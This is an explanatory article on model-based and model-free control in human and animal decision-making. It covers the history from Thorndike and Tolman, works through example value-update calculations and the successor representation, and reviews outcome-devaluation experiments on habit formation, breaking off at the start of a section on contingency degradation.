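# Model-based and model-free control in human decision-making, and what happens when they disagree

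## Planning and habit as two ways to value an action

Model-based and model-free control are two ways a person or animal can value an action before taking it. Model-based control uses a learned map of the situation to predict where the action will lead and what that result is now worth. Model-free control uses a stored running estimate of the reward that has followed the action in the past, with no record of what the reward was. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, a field that began largely in computer science and studies how machines and animals can learn from reward and punishment which actions to take.

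A woman drives to work over the same bridge every morning. One day, before she leaves, she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed. If she plans, she pictures the roads to her office without the bridge and finds that the best remaining route turns right at the end of her street instead of left. If she relies on what has worked before, she turns left, because turning left has brought her to work on time several hundred times and the news doesn't change that record. Drummond and Niv give a similar example of the second case in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Someone who has moved house can plan the new way home from work, but may take the turn to the old address while chatting to a friend.

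On every other morning, both methods lead her to turn left, so an observer could not tell which one she was using. Nearly all of the research faces this difficulty, which is why experimenters change something after a person has learned a task. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) observed in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that many algorithms lead to good behaviour, so a system's characteristic mistakes reveal more about how it works than its successes do.

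### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation a person is in, such as waiting at the end of the street. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. A *transition* is the move to the next state after an action, and its probability is often known. Turning left might lead to a clear bridge 90% of the time and a traffic jam 10% of the time. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is, and punishments are negative rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

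The *value* of an action in a state is the sum of the rewards a person can expect from that point onward if she takes it. Turning left at the end of the street is valuable because it lets her arrive on time twenty minutes later, even though the turn itself isn't pleasant. Problems with several steps are hard because an early choice can matter a great deal but only lead to reward much later.

The *internal model*, or map, used in model-based control consists of the transitions and the rewards. Daw and colleagues split the rewards into outcomes (which food is at the end of the maze) and utilities (how much the animal currently wants that food). Most work in reinforcement learning merges the two. The split is useful in psychology because a family of experiments changes only the utility. For example, when a rat has eaten its fill, a food pellet is still the same outcome, but its utility is lower.

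With such a model, a planner can start from the current state, follow each possible action to the states it may lead to, do the same from those states, and add up the rewards along every path. The number of paths multiplies with each step, so comparing all of them soon becomes impossible. A real planner therefore has to prune, leaving some branches unexplored, and may miss a reward or a loss on one of them.

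Model-free control avoids the search. It stores a single number, the *cached value*, for each action in a situation, and the person picks the action with the highest value. Experience adjusts this value through the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that was expected before. If the drive goes worse than usual, the error is negative and the cached value of turning left falls (the update equations come in the next section). Choosing this way takes almost no computation, but the cached value is only a total. News that one stretch of the route is gone cannot change it because, as Drummond and Niv explain, the information needed to pick out the affected part was never stored. The driver has to meet the barrier and be late, possibly more than once, before the cached value of turning left drops far enough for her to choose another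 route.

Model-free control can go wrong after a single good experience, as well as through old routine. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) describes a student who goes to the main cafeteria for lunch and happens to find samples from a new café elsewhere on campus, which are far better than the cafeteria's food. The next day, a student using a model-based strategy would go to the café, while one using a model-free strategy would return to the cafeteria, with more confidence than before, because going there led to a good meal. Model-free learning credits the action taken, however unusual the path from that action to the reward. The two-step task, the most widely used laboratory test of the two methods, depends on cases with this structure.

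### From Thorndike to reinforcement learning

The idea behind model-free control is more than a century old. In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) used two laws to explain how animals learn, for example how cats learn to get out of closed boxes. Under one of them, the law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike reasoned that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn to if the door took five hundred seconds to open. On this theory, satisfaction strengthens the link between situation and response without becoming part of what the animal learns, so the cat acquires a tendency to turn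 the button in that box but no expectation of food.

Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, receives less attention in accounts of reinforcement learning. It holds that the connection between a situation and a response also strengthens in proportion to how often the animal has made that response there. Thorndike wrote that an indifferent response made often may become more closely connected with a situation than a more satisfying one made rarely. He believed the two laws together accounted for all learning, including human reasoning.

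Edward Tolman, another American psychologist, thought this account was far too simple. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the field's history, recount how defenders of stimulus-response theory compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman caricatured the result as a rat responding "helplessly" to one stimulus after another. He proposed instead that a rat in a maze forms a map of it. The classic evidence is latent learning, in which rats first wander through a maze that contains no reward. When food later appears somewhere in the maze, these rats learn to reach it faster than rats new to the maze. They must have learned something about the layout without any satisfaction to reinforce it, which the law of effect has trouble explaining.

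A later experiment supports the same point without a maze. Thirsty rats learn to press a lever, some for plain water and some for a salt solution, though they have no need for salt at the time. The experimenters then deprive both groups of salt and give them access to the lever, which no longer delivers any liquid. The rats trained with the salt solution press more. They must have kept some record of what the lever used to deliver, and a cached value alone does not include that information.

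Dolan and Dayan describe a laboratory version of the closed bridge, a maze that Tolman devised with his colleague Honzik. A short, a medium and a long path lead to the goal. A boulder can block only the short path, or it can sit further along and block the medium path as well. After finding the boulder and returning to the start, a rat that plans with a map can work out whether the medium path is still open. A model-free learner has learned only that the short path failed, so it tries the path with the next highest value, the medium one, whether or not it is open.

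It is debatable how closely Tolman resembled a modern cognitive scientist. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps in the light of later psychology badly distorts it. For the history of model-based control, Tolman's experiments matter more than his allegiances.

Mazes were poorly suited to settling the argument, because an experimenter can hardly control everything a moving rat sees. A rat might also find its way by some special sense of geometry, or simply approach places that have become attractive, without knowing what its actions bring about. From the early 1980s, the British psychologist Anthony Dickinson and others therefore studied lever pressing instead. Dolan and Dayan set out the two criteria from this work. A *goal-directed action* must reflect knowledge of the link between the action and its outcome, and the animal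 must want that outcome when it chooses. To test these criteria, experimenters deliver the outcome whether or not the animal acts, or make the outcome unwanted, and then check whether the animal responds less. A *habit* is behaviour that a cue triggers and that persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

Dickinson concluded in *Actions and habits* (1985) that the same activity can be a planned action or a habit, depending on the training behind it, so the movement alone doesn't show which it is. He also doubted that the amount of training alone turns an action into a habit. His explanation was that a well-practised animal stops experiencing any correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat that presses a lever at a steady rate all day, for example, has little chance to find out how much reward it would lose by pressing less. In support, he pointed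 out that even brief training produces habits when the reward schedule keeps that correlation low. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give learning to drive as a human example. A beginner plans each manoeuvre, and some months later changes gear without thinking.

The translation into reinforcement learning started with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, traces the idea that dopamine signals a reward prediction error to a 1997 paper by Schultz and colleagues. That gave model-free learning a plausible basis in the brain, but it left out everything Tolman had cared about. In 2005, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, by Daw, Niv and Dayan, matched habits with cached values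 and goal-directed action with search through a model, a pairing that has organised the field since. The match rests on the fact that a rat acting on a cached value, like a rat acting from habit, keeps pressing for food it no longer wants because the stored value has not changed, while a rat that searches a model presses less at once, as in goal-directed action. The proposal also gave a reason for a brain to have both methods. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, caching avoids a long and error-prone computation, and each is more accurate in some circumstances.

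Three parts of the brain recur in the evidence. The striatum, deep in the forebrain, helps select actions. In rats, its dorsolateral part supports habits and its dorsomedial part supports goal-directed action. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contributes to planning, although Daw and colleagues called the evidence for this "rather more flimsy" when they proposed the scheme. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to both regions, and their brief bursts of firing resemble reward prediction errors.

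### Two pairs of terms that may not match

"Goal-directed" and "habit" describe behaviour, while "model-based" and "model-free" describe computations, which nobody observes directly. Experimenters test whether an action is goal-directed or habitual by changing the value of the outcome, or the link between action and outcome, and seeing whether the person stops. People who keep working for a reward they no longer want are showing a habit by definition, but it is a hypothesis that a cached value produced it.

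Many researchers still treat the two pairs as the same. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014) describes the computational pair as an account of "the same construct" as the behavioural pair, and attributes to Dolan and Dayan the view that model-based choices are goal-directed by definition. But Dolan and Dayan warned in their review that ideas such as "model based" and "goal directed" are "almost certainly not fully commensurable". Daw, Niv and Dayan had also noticed a gap at the start. In the psychologists' theory, a habit links a stimulus to a response and involves no estimate of value, and Daw and colleagues wrote only that their own quantities "broadly parallel" these associations. They added that the idea of a response-outcome link becomes unclear when several actions and outcomes follow one another, as they normally do outside the laboratory.

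The pairs can fail to match in several ways. Collins and Cockburn point out that a planner has to identify the goal, search the model for a path and then act on the plan. If any of these steps fails, say because the person has not taken in that the reward is now worthless, the behaviour looks model-free even though no cached value was involved. A model-free learner that describes its situation in enough detail, or draws on working memory, can also adapt to a change quickly enough to look like a planner. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. They argue that habits may grow from repetition alone, as in Thorndike's law of exercise, in which case habits contain no values and model-free learning belongs with goal-directed control. Whether they are right has long been disputed, and some of the evidence dates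 from 2026.

The student in the cafeteria shows why the distinction matters. Going back after one good lunch is clearly a model-free choice, but hardly anyone would call it a habit. A task that detects such choices may therefore reveal little about the driver who turns left toward a closed bridge after making the same turn on several hundred mornings.

Model-free and model-based control also match only partly with fast and slow thinking, the "System 1" and "System 2" of popular psychology. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) associates model-free decisions with the impulsive System 1 and model-based decisions with the deliberative System 2. This fits how quickly each makes a choice, since looking up a stored value takes less time than searching through possible futures. But model-free control is slow to learn, because its values need a good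 deal of trial and error to become accurate, whereas model-based control can learn from a single piece of news, such as a radio bulletin. Fast thinking also involves more than stored reward. *Dual-process theories and consciousness* (2016) characterises it by cues and heuristics, or rules of thumb, and a rule of thumb can guide someone through a situation in which they have no history of reward.

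Collins and Cockburn conclude that the various two-system theories differ in scope and formal detail and are not interchangeable. Drummond and Niv note that model-free choices are optimal once learning has converged, and they stay optimal as long as the rewards and transitions do not change. Model-free control therefore does not deserve the reputation for irrationality that System 1 has in some accounts.

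## How each method computes a value

A driver who relies on cached values may need several bad mornings before she gives up her usual route. How many she needs depends on the rule that updates those values, which fits on one line:

Q ← Q + α × (reward + value of next step − Q)

Q is the cached value of the action she has just taken, in the situation where she took it. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q. The reward is what she received immediately after the action, which is often zero. The value of the next step is the cached value of the action she takes next, and it stands in for all later rewards. The sum of the reward and the value of the next step is a new estimate of what the action is worth. The reward prediction error is that estimate minus the old Q.

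The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far Q moves toward each new estimate. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway each time. For a single action that gives its reward immediately, Q becomes a weighted average of past rewards in which the latest has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A higher α makes a person respond faster to real changes, but also to flukes. At α = 1, the new estimate replaces Q entirely, so one unlucky morning would erase the effect of several hundred good ones.

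Most formal versions also multiply the value of the next step by a discount factor, γ, usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The examples in this section leave it out.

### How value travels back along a sequence

Suppose a man walks to a café near his home for his morning coffee. This takes two actions: setting out, which brings him to the corner, and going in, which brings him to the counter. The coffee is worth 10 to him and the walk is worth nothing. The cached value of each action starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5.

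On the first trip, setting out earns no reward and leads to an action whose cached value is still 0, so there is no error and its value stays at 0. Going in earns 10 where he expected 0, and its value rises to 5. On the second trip, setting out leads to an action worth 5, so its value rises to 2.5, while the value of going in rises to 7.5. After the third trip, setting out is worth 5 and going in is worth 8.75. Both values end up close to 10, but setting out lags because value moves back by only one action per trip. In a sequence of ten actions, the first would gain no value until the tenth trip.

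The eligibility parameter, λ, can speed this up. Each action leaves a trace that is multiplied by λ at every further step, and a prediction error changes the value of each earlier action in proportion to its remaining trace. With λ = 0, as in the trips just described, the trace vanishes at once and an error affects only the latest action. With λ = 1, the trace does not fade, so the positive error at the counter also applies in full to setting out, and both values rise to 5 on the first trip. Even then, the error updates only the actions the man took on that trip.

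### How a planner works out the same number

A planner stores no running total for setting out. He computes its value when he needs it:

value of an action = reward + sum over possible next situations of (probability × best value there)

In symbols, where s is the situation, a the action, and s′ and a′ the situation and action that come next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of each transition, and "max" takes the value of the best action available in the next situation. The planner finds that value by applying the same equation one step later, and repeats this until no rewards remain.

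If the café is open, going in is worth 10 to the man. Setting out is certain to bring him to the corner, so it is worth 1 × 10 = 10, which matches a well-trained cached value. If he then hears a rumour that the café has closed and gives it a 70% chance of being true, setting out is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. If a kiosk next door sells coffee worth 6 to him, that is the best he can get when the café is shut, so setting out is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. He can calculate this value without ever having found the café shut.

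The model is also learned from experience, but the learner needs less from that experience. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains that a model-based learner stores only one-step predictions of what immediately follows an action, and strings them together when making a choice. Someone who passes the café from another direction and sees the shutters down has therefore learned enough to change his choice.

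### What happens when the café closes

After months of good coffee, the man has a cached value of 10 for both setting out and going in. Then the café closes for good, there is no kiosk, and a neighbour tells him so. If he plans, he changes one link in his model so that the corner no longer leads to the counter. Going in is now worth 0, so setting out is worth 0 too. Coffee at home is worth 4, so he makes it there that same morning.

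If he relies on cached values, the neighbour's news doesn't change them, because the update rule uses only rewards and the values of steps he has actually taken. He compares 10 with 4 and sets out. Suppose that he always chooses the higher value and always goes as far as the door once he is out, and that α = 0.5 and λ = 0. In the table, each error is the fresh estimate minus the old value, and each new value is the old value plus half the error.

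| Wasted trip | Error for setting out | New value of setting out | Error for going in | New value of going in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 7.5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 − 7.5 = −5 | 5 | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 − 5 = −3.75 | 3.125 | 0 − 1.25 = −1.25 | 0.625 |

The first trip does not change the value of setting out, because going in still has its old value of 10 when he reaches the corner. The disappointment at the door lowers only the value of going in. The value of setting out starts to fall on the next day's trip, and it falls gradually. After the third trip it is 5, still more than 4, so he walks once more. After the fourth it is 3.125, so he stays at home.

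The value then stays at 3.125, because the rule updates an action's value only when he takes that action. If the café reopened, he would keep drinking coffee at home until something else led him to try the walk again.

Other settings shorten the delay. With λ = 0.5 he stops after three trips. With λ = 1 he stops after two, as the value of setting out falls to 5 and then 2.5. With α = 1 and λ = 0 he also needs two trips, since the first still leaves setting out at 10. With both at 1 he needs only one. He needs at least one trip under any setting, which is why Russek and colleagues call the difference between the methods categorical. After some changes in the world, a planner can choose correctly at the first attempt, but a purely model-free learner cannot, however fast it learns.

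### What each method costs

Planning takes time at the moment of choice. With three actions at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences to compare. If each action can lead to two situations, there are about 60 million paths. A planner can save work by using one value for each situation, however many paths lead there, but it then has to go over all the situations repeatedly. The model also takes up memory. For a task with 100 situations and four actions in each, it has 40,000 transition probabilities, compared with 400 cached values, although most of the probabilities are zero if each action has only a few possible results.

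Errors also add up. If each remembered link has a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step forecast has only about a 60% chance of being right throughout, and pruning adds more mistakes. Kool, Cushman and Gershman point out in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that planning also takes mental resources away from other tasks. The advantage of planning, they note, is that a local correction has global effects. When someone learns that a road is closed, they change that part of the model, and the value of every route that uses the road changes too.

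Caching has the opposite trade-off. Choosing is quick, but model-free methods need fresh data whenever something changes, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a 2026 paper, describes them as "data-hungry". In most theories, which system gets control depends in some way on this trade-off, but a choice may also rest on a weighted mixture of both systems' values.

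One compromise is to plan a few steps ahead and use cached values for the rest. Daw and colleagues note that such combinations are common in machine learning. How much this helps depends on how far away the change is. If the man with the closed café looks only one step ahead, he pictures the corner, looks up the cached value of going in, finds 10 and sets out. Russek and colleagues simulated a learner that looked one step ahead in a version of Tolman's latent learning maze, and it learned nothing about the route from discovering where the food was.

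### The successor representation

A cached value mixes together where an action leads and how good it is to be there. In 1993 a different way of storing experience kept the two apart. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that the kind of learning rule that produces cached values can also learn which situations tend to follow which. The result is the *successor representation*, a table of how often a person can expect to visit each later situation, starting from the present one and behaving as usual. A separate list holds the reward in each situation. The value is then a simple sum:

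value = sum over later situations of (expected visits × reward there)

The man would store one expected visit to the corner and one to the counter for the action of setting out. With rewards of 0 and 10 in those places, setting out is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. This takes one round of multiplication and addition, however long the route, so choosing is nearly as quick as looking up a cached value. But the method needs more memory, since a task with 100 situations requires a table of 10,000 entries.

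Suppose the café changes its beans. The man tries the new coffee at a friend's house and finds it worth only 2. He lowers the stored reward for the counter to 2, which also lowers the value of setting out to 2, so he stays at home without making a wasted trip. If the café closes instead, he does much worse, and no better than he would with cached values. The coffee hasn't changed, so the stored reward for the counter remains 10, and the table still contains one expected visit to the counter after setting out. News about the door can correct the entry for going in, but the entry for setting out changes only when he makes the trip himself. If the expected visits follow the same update rule with α = 0.5 and λ = 0, the value of setting out after each of the first four wasted trips is 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.125.

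Russek and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulated versions of Tolman's mazes. Their learner first wandered at random and built its table. They then repeatedly placed it at the spot with the reward, without letting it approach from anywhere else. When returned to the start, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward. In the detour task, they placed it next to a new barrier until it learned that the way was blocked. When returned to the start, it still headed for the barrier. They tried a wide range of settings and found none that let it solve the detour task.

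A less obvious weakness is that the table is only correct if the man keeps behaving as usual. Suppose walking the other way from home takes him to the station, where he always buys a newspaper, worth 3 to him, and never stops at the coffee stall. The stall gets a new owner, and a colleague brings him a cup worth 15. He stores the new reward, but his table contains no expected visits to the stall, so he still values going to the station at 1 × 3 + 0 × 15 = 3 and walks to the café for 10. A planner would work out that buying coffee is now the best action at the station and go there. Russek and colleagues call a test with this structure *policy revaluation*, because the person has to recognize that a later choice on the route should change. They also simulated a learner that rebuilds its table of expected visits from one-step transitions before each choice. It managed the detour but still failed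 policy revaluation, because it calculated those visits from its old pattern of choices.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested how 520 people respond to all of these changes in an online experiment. Their main analysis of learning strategies used 130 low-risk drinkers, who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. Participants first learned which of four paths through ten situations paid best. They then started from the middle several times and saw that either a reward or a connection had changed. Finally, they chose from the beginning again, without feedback. They often switched to the new best path when a reward had changed, but when a connection had changed, they switched no more often than people changed paths by mistake in a control condition.

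The results so far seem to fit the successor representation, and pure planning, pure caching and a mixture of the two all fail to explain them. But participants coped with policy revaluation about as well as with ordinary changes of reward, while the standard successor representation predicts that they would fail at policy revaluation. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may plan with a model but learn about connections more slowly than about rewards. Or they may use a successor representation that assumes random choices and so covers paths they rarely take. They could have formed one in the opening trials, which led everyone down each path once.

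Musial and colleagues favour the random-choice version, combined with some model-free control. It fitted the choices somewhat better, and people responded faster after a changed connection (about 529 milliseconds on average) than after a changed reward (about 576), which is unexpected if they searched through a model each time. They concede that the data are not decisive. They also came up with the random-choice version after seeing the results, and it needs extra assumptions about when people stop updating the table. The experiment is stronger evidence against the standard successor representation than for any particular replacement.

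### Dyna

Another way to combine the two methods is to plan in advance. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, a 2025 review, credits the idea to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who introduced the *Dyna* algorithm in 1991. A Dyna learner keeps cached values and builds a model, updating both from experience as it acts. Between actions, it draws imagined steps from the model and applies the ordinary model-free update to each one, as though it had taken that step. When it has to choose, it only needs to look up a cached value.

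In the café example, the man hears the news in the evening, corrects his model and imagines the trip repeatedly before bed. If he imagines it from start to finish, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0, the arithmetic is the same as in the table of wasted trips, and setting out is worth 3.125 after four imagined trips. He stays at home the next morning without having made a wasted trip. Working backwards takes one fewer round. If he imagines finding the door locked before he imagines setting out, each drop in the value of going in lowers the value of setting out in the same round, and the value of setting out falls to 7.5, 5 and then 3.125. The order matters much more over long sequences, and *Exploring replay* describes a method called prioritized sweeping, which chooses the imagined steps that will improve the cached values most. There is some evidence that people do something similar at rest. *Offline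 replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* found that signs of replay during breaks were associated with better replanning afterwards.

Dyna's values come close to a planner's after enough imagined steps, but with too few it is an ordinary model-free learner. It also has trouble with a truly new situation, because it has had no chance to prepare and doesn't plan on the spot. Russek and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that uses replay to update the table of expected visits instead of the cached values. After 10,000 replayed steps, the hybrid passed the policy revaluation test. With less replay, it could still adapt to a changed reward, while Dyna failed every test.

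### Telling the methods apart

The table shows whether each method makes the right first choice after the person learns about a change at the place where it happened, without repeating the whole trip.

| Method | A distant reward changes | A connection changes | A reward appears where the person never used to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free control | No | No | No |
| Successor representation (standard) | Yes | No | No |
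| Dyna, with little time between choices | No | No | No |
| Dyna, with ample time between choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model-based control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter can distinguish the successor representation from model-free control by changing a distant reward. Distinguishing it from planning requires changing a connection or using policy revaluation, although people may pass one of these tests and fail the other, as in the apartment experiment.

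Whether a Dyna learner adapts depends more on timing than on the kind of change. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest between learning and test, or filling it with a distracting task. This should leave a Dyna learner with outdated values, while someone who plans at the moment of choice should still adapt. Time pressure during the choice should slow or disrupt a planner's search but hardly affect a Dyna learner who has already updated their values.

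Many experiments used to separate planning from habit change how much a reward is worth but leave the connections unchanged. Musial and colleagues point out that a person using the successor representation would therefore seem goal-directed in outcome devaluation and the two-step task. Passing such a test rules out pure reliance on cached values, but it does not prove that the person searched a model.

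## Experiments that make a reward worthless

The classic way to tell planning from habit is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a reward unwanted after training and then checks whether the trained action continues. In the original version of the test, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses.

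No pellets arrive during this last step, however much the rat presses. If pellets did arrive, a rat relying on a cached value would lower that value a little with each unwanted pellet, and could soon look like a rat that had planned. Without pellets it can't learn this way, so a rat that presses less from the start must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever gives pellets, and that pellets are now unpleasant.

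Any animal eventually stops responding when the reward is left out, so experimenters keep the test short and compare the devalued action with one whose reward is still valued. If the animal performs both actions equally often, that is evidence of a habit, but a weak devaluation or a confused participant can produce the same result.

### The pattern in rats

After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the basis for the idea that repetition gradually moves control from one system to another. Damage to particular brain areas can also shift control between the systems.

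The change with long training is clearest when the rat has one lever and one kind of food. Rats that learn two actions for two different rewards stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain this in their 2005 theory of the two systems. They proposed that two actions divide up the animal's experience, so each cached value stays unreliable for longer and planning keeps control. Dickinson's older idea would also explain it, because a rat that moves between two levers keeps finding that one reward stops when it leaves the lever that produces it.

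Dickinson pointed out that the reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, a reward comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, the first press after some time has passed earns the reward, so pressing faster earns little extra and habits form sooner. The first human experiment described below used an interval schedule for that reason.

### One day of training against three

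Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, closely adapted the rat experiments for people. Thirty-two volunteers, who had fasted for at least six hours, lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips, which they ate afterwards. One abstract picture meant that one button could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different button could earn chips. People pressed as often as they liked. Each second, a reward had a one in ten chance of becoming available for the next press. Half the volunteers trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the others trained six times as long over three days.

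Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed for it about as much as for the other food. According to their ratings, both groups had lost their appetite for the eaten food to a similar degree, so appetite probably doesn't explain the difference. Tricomi and colleagues excluded one outlier, leaving 31 people, but the result held with everyone included.

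This design has two actions and two rewards, like the one that keeps rats goal-directed. However, the volunteers never had to choose between the buttons, because each picture called for only one of them. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) write in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* that separate cues like these encourage people to link each cue to its own response.

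In 2018, this was still the only published experiment in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues had been trying to produce the effect since 2011. They reported five attempts, each planned with at least 24 people per group. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made the pedal for that side pointless. The second attempt used a loud noise instead of a shock. In the third, participants responded to pictures to earn rewards, some of which later lost their value. The last two repeated the task that Tricomi and colleagues had used.

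Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments. People kept responding for devalued outcomes to some extent, especially in the two repeats, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that the amount of training did not affect how often they did so. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes another failure to strengthen habits, in which participants received five times as many avoidance trials within one session and did no worse on the habit test.

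The avoidance experiments are weak evidence against the 2009 result, because a few dozen trials in one session is far less practice than three days of button pressing. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*. Four laboratories registered their main analyses in advance and repeated the snack experiment outside the scanner with 306 people. People pressed less for the devalued food in all five data sets, and the length of training did not significantly change the size of that drop in any of them. When Pool and colleagues combined their data with the earlier snack experiments, giving 402 people in total, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after short training and 0.41 after long training. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due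 to chance.

Pool and colleagues wondered whether the 2009 result depended on testing people in a scanner. Anxious people may avoid scanner studies, and in an exploratory analysis, longer training seemed to produce habits only in people with little anxiety and related stress. But Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a scanner in 2023 and also found no effect of training. After so many failures to replicate the 2009 result in larger samples, the simplest explanation is that it arose by chance in a small group.

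### Fast habits or food that people still wanted

People differed widely in how they responded, which the averages did not show. Pool and colleagues used a statistical model to divide their participants into two clusters by how much devaluation had changed their pressing. Only 94 of the 306 had clearly adjusted. The other 212 had changed little or not at all, and they made up about two thirds of each training group (101 of 149 after short training and 111 of 157 after long training).

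Pool and colleagues suggested that most people had already formed a habit on the first day, so two more days of training could add little. On this account, the comparison failed because the task produces habits too easily. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and drew the same conclusion. Both groups considered the task useful for studying habits, though it could not show how training builds them.

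Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They argue that a habit system would do harm if it made an action habitual after half an hour, before the person could tell whether the situation was stable. Even if habits did form that quickly, those formed in one day should be weaker than those formed in three, and a good test should detect the difference. They think many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food. Participants did not have to eat what they earned during the test, and someone who is full of chocolate now may want it later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, for fear of being judged, or kept pressing out of boredom. They also cite a study of smokers who had smoked until they wanted no more but kept working for cigarettes, knowing that they would want them again.

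To remove these reasons for pressing, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. Over one day or three, students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. They then got a message announcing a crisis, after which one of the two, for example gold, would reduce their earnings. The main analysis covered 107 of the 123 students and excluded the 16 who had not learned which picture led to which reward.

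Training length again had no significant effect on how much the students adjusted. This time, 71 of the 107 fell into the cluster that clearly adjusted, or 66% compared with 31% in the multi-laboratory study. The share in that cluster was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). This counts against the idea that one day had already produced habits in most people, because at least as many should then have shown them after three days. Even the remaining 36 students mostly responded less for the reward that now cost them money. Some of them never pressed for it during the test, and fell into the other cluster only because they had pressed so little during training that their rate could hardly fall.

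The students who rated the devalued reward as less unpleasant tended to change their behaviour less. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier snack data and found correlations of 0.20 in the multi-laboratory study and 0.28 in the study by Gera and colleagues. How far a person's hunger had fallen made no difference in either study.

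Those correlations are real but modest. They leave most of the variation between people unexplained, and they come from exploratory analyses. The experiment had no comparison group that worked for food, so the change of reward and the change from eating to reading an announcement may both have contributed to the results. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted one cluster of goal-directed people but found two. Their results make habits formed within a day unlikely as a general explanation, and they show that continued pressing is poor evidence of a habit unless the experimenter has checked that the person pressing no longer wants the reward. The students may still have formed habits, because the test had no time pressure and a student with a strong urge to press could notice it and hold back.

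### When people don't know what they are working for

A person can also fail a devaluation test because they don't know which outcome their action produces. In a common version, the slips-of-action task, a picture of bananas might mean that pressing the right-hand key earns a coconut. During training every fruit is worth points, so a participant can do well by learning "bananas, press right" and ignoring the coconut. When coconuts later start to lose the participant points, they keep pressing the key because they don't know that the bananas lead to a coconut. They are still trying to earn points, so the action is goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

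Watson and colleagues designed a game to prevent this. Vans and scooters carried ice creams across the screen, and participants pressed a key to collect them. Only half of the ice creams earned points in any training block, and participants lost points for collecting the others, so they had to learn what each vehicle was carrying. Later, some ice creams changed in value. Participants made more errors with these than with ice creams whose value had not changed, as one would expect if practised responses were interfering. This happened both when they had to start pressing and when they had to stop.

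In the first experiment, with 28 people in the analysis, some vehicles appeared three times as often as others during training. Participants reported that their responses to the well-practised vehicles felt more automatic, but they were no worse at changing those responses. Practice may therefore make responses feel more automatic well before it makes them harder to change. In a second experiment with longer training, however, people who reported more automatic responses also made more slips when an outcome lost its value.

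### Making the action pointless

An experimenter can also keep the reward's value the same but change whether the action is needed to get it, a method called contingency degradation. This tests the other half of the definition of a goal-directed action, knowledge of the link between action and outcome. A person acting out of habit should keep responding even when doing nothing would earn more reward.

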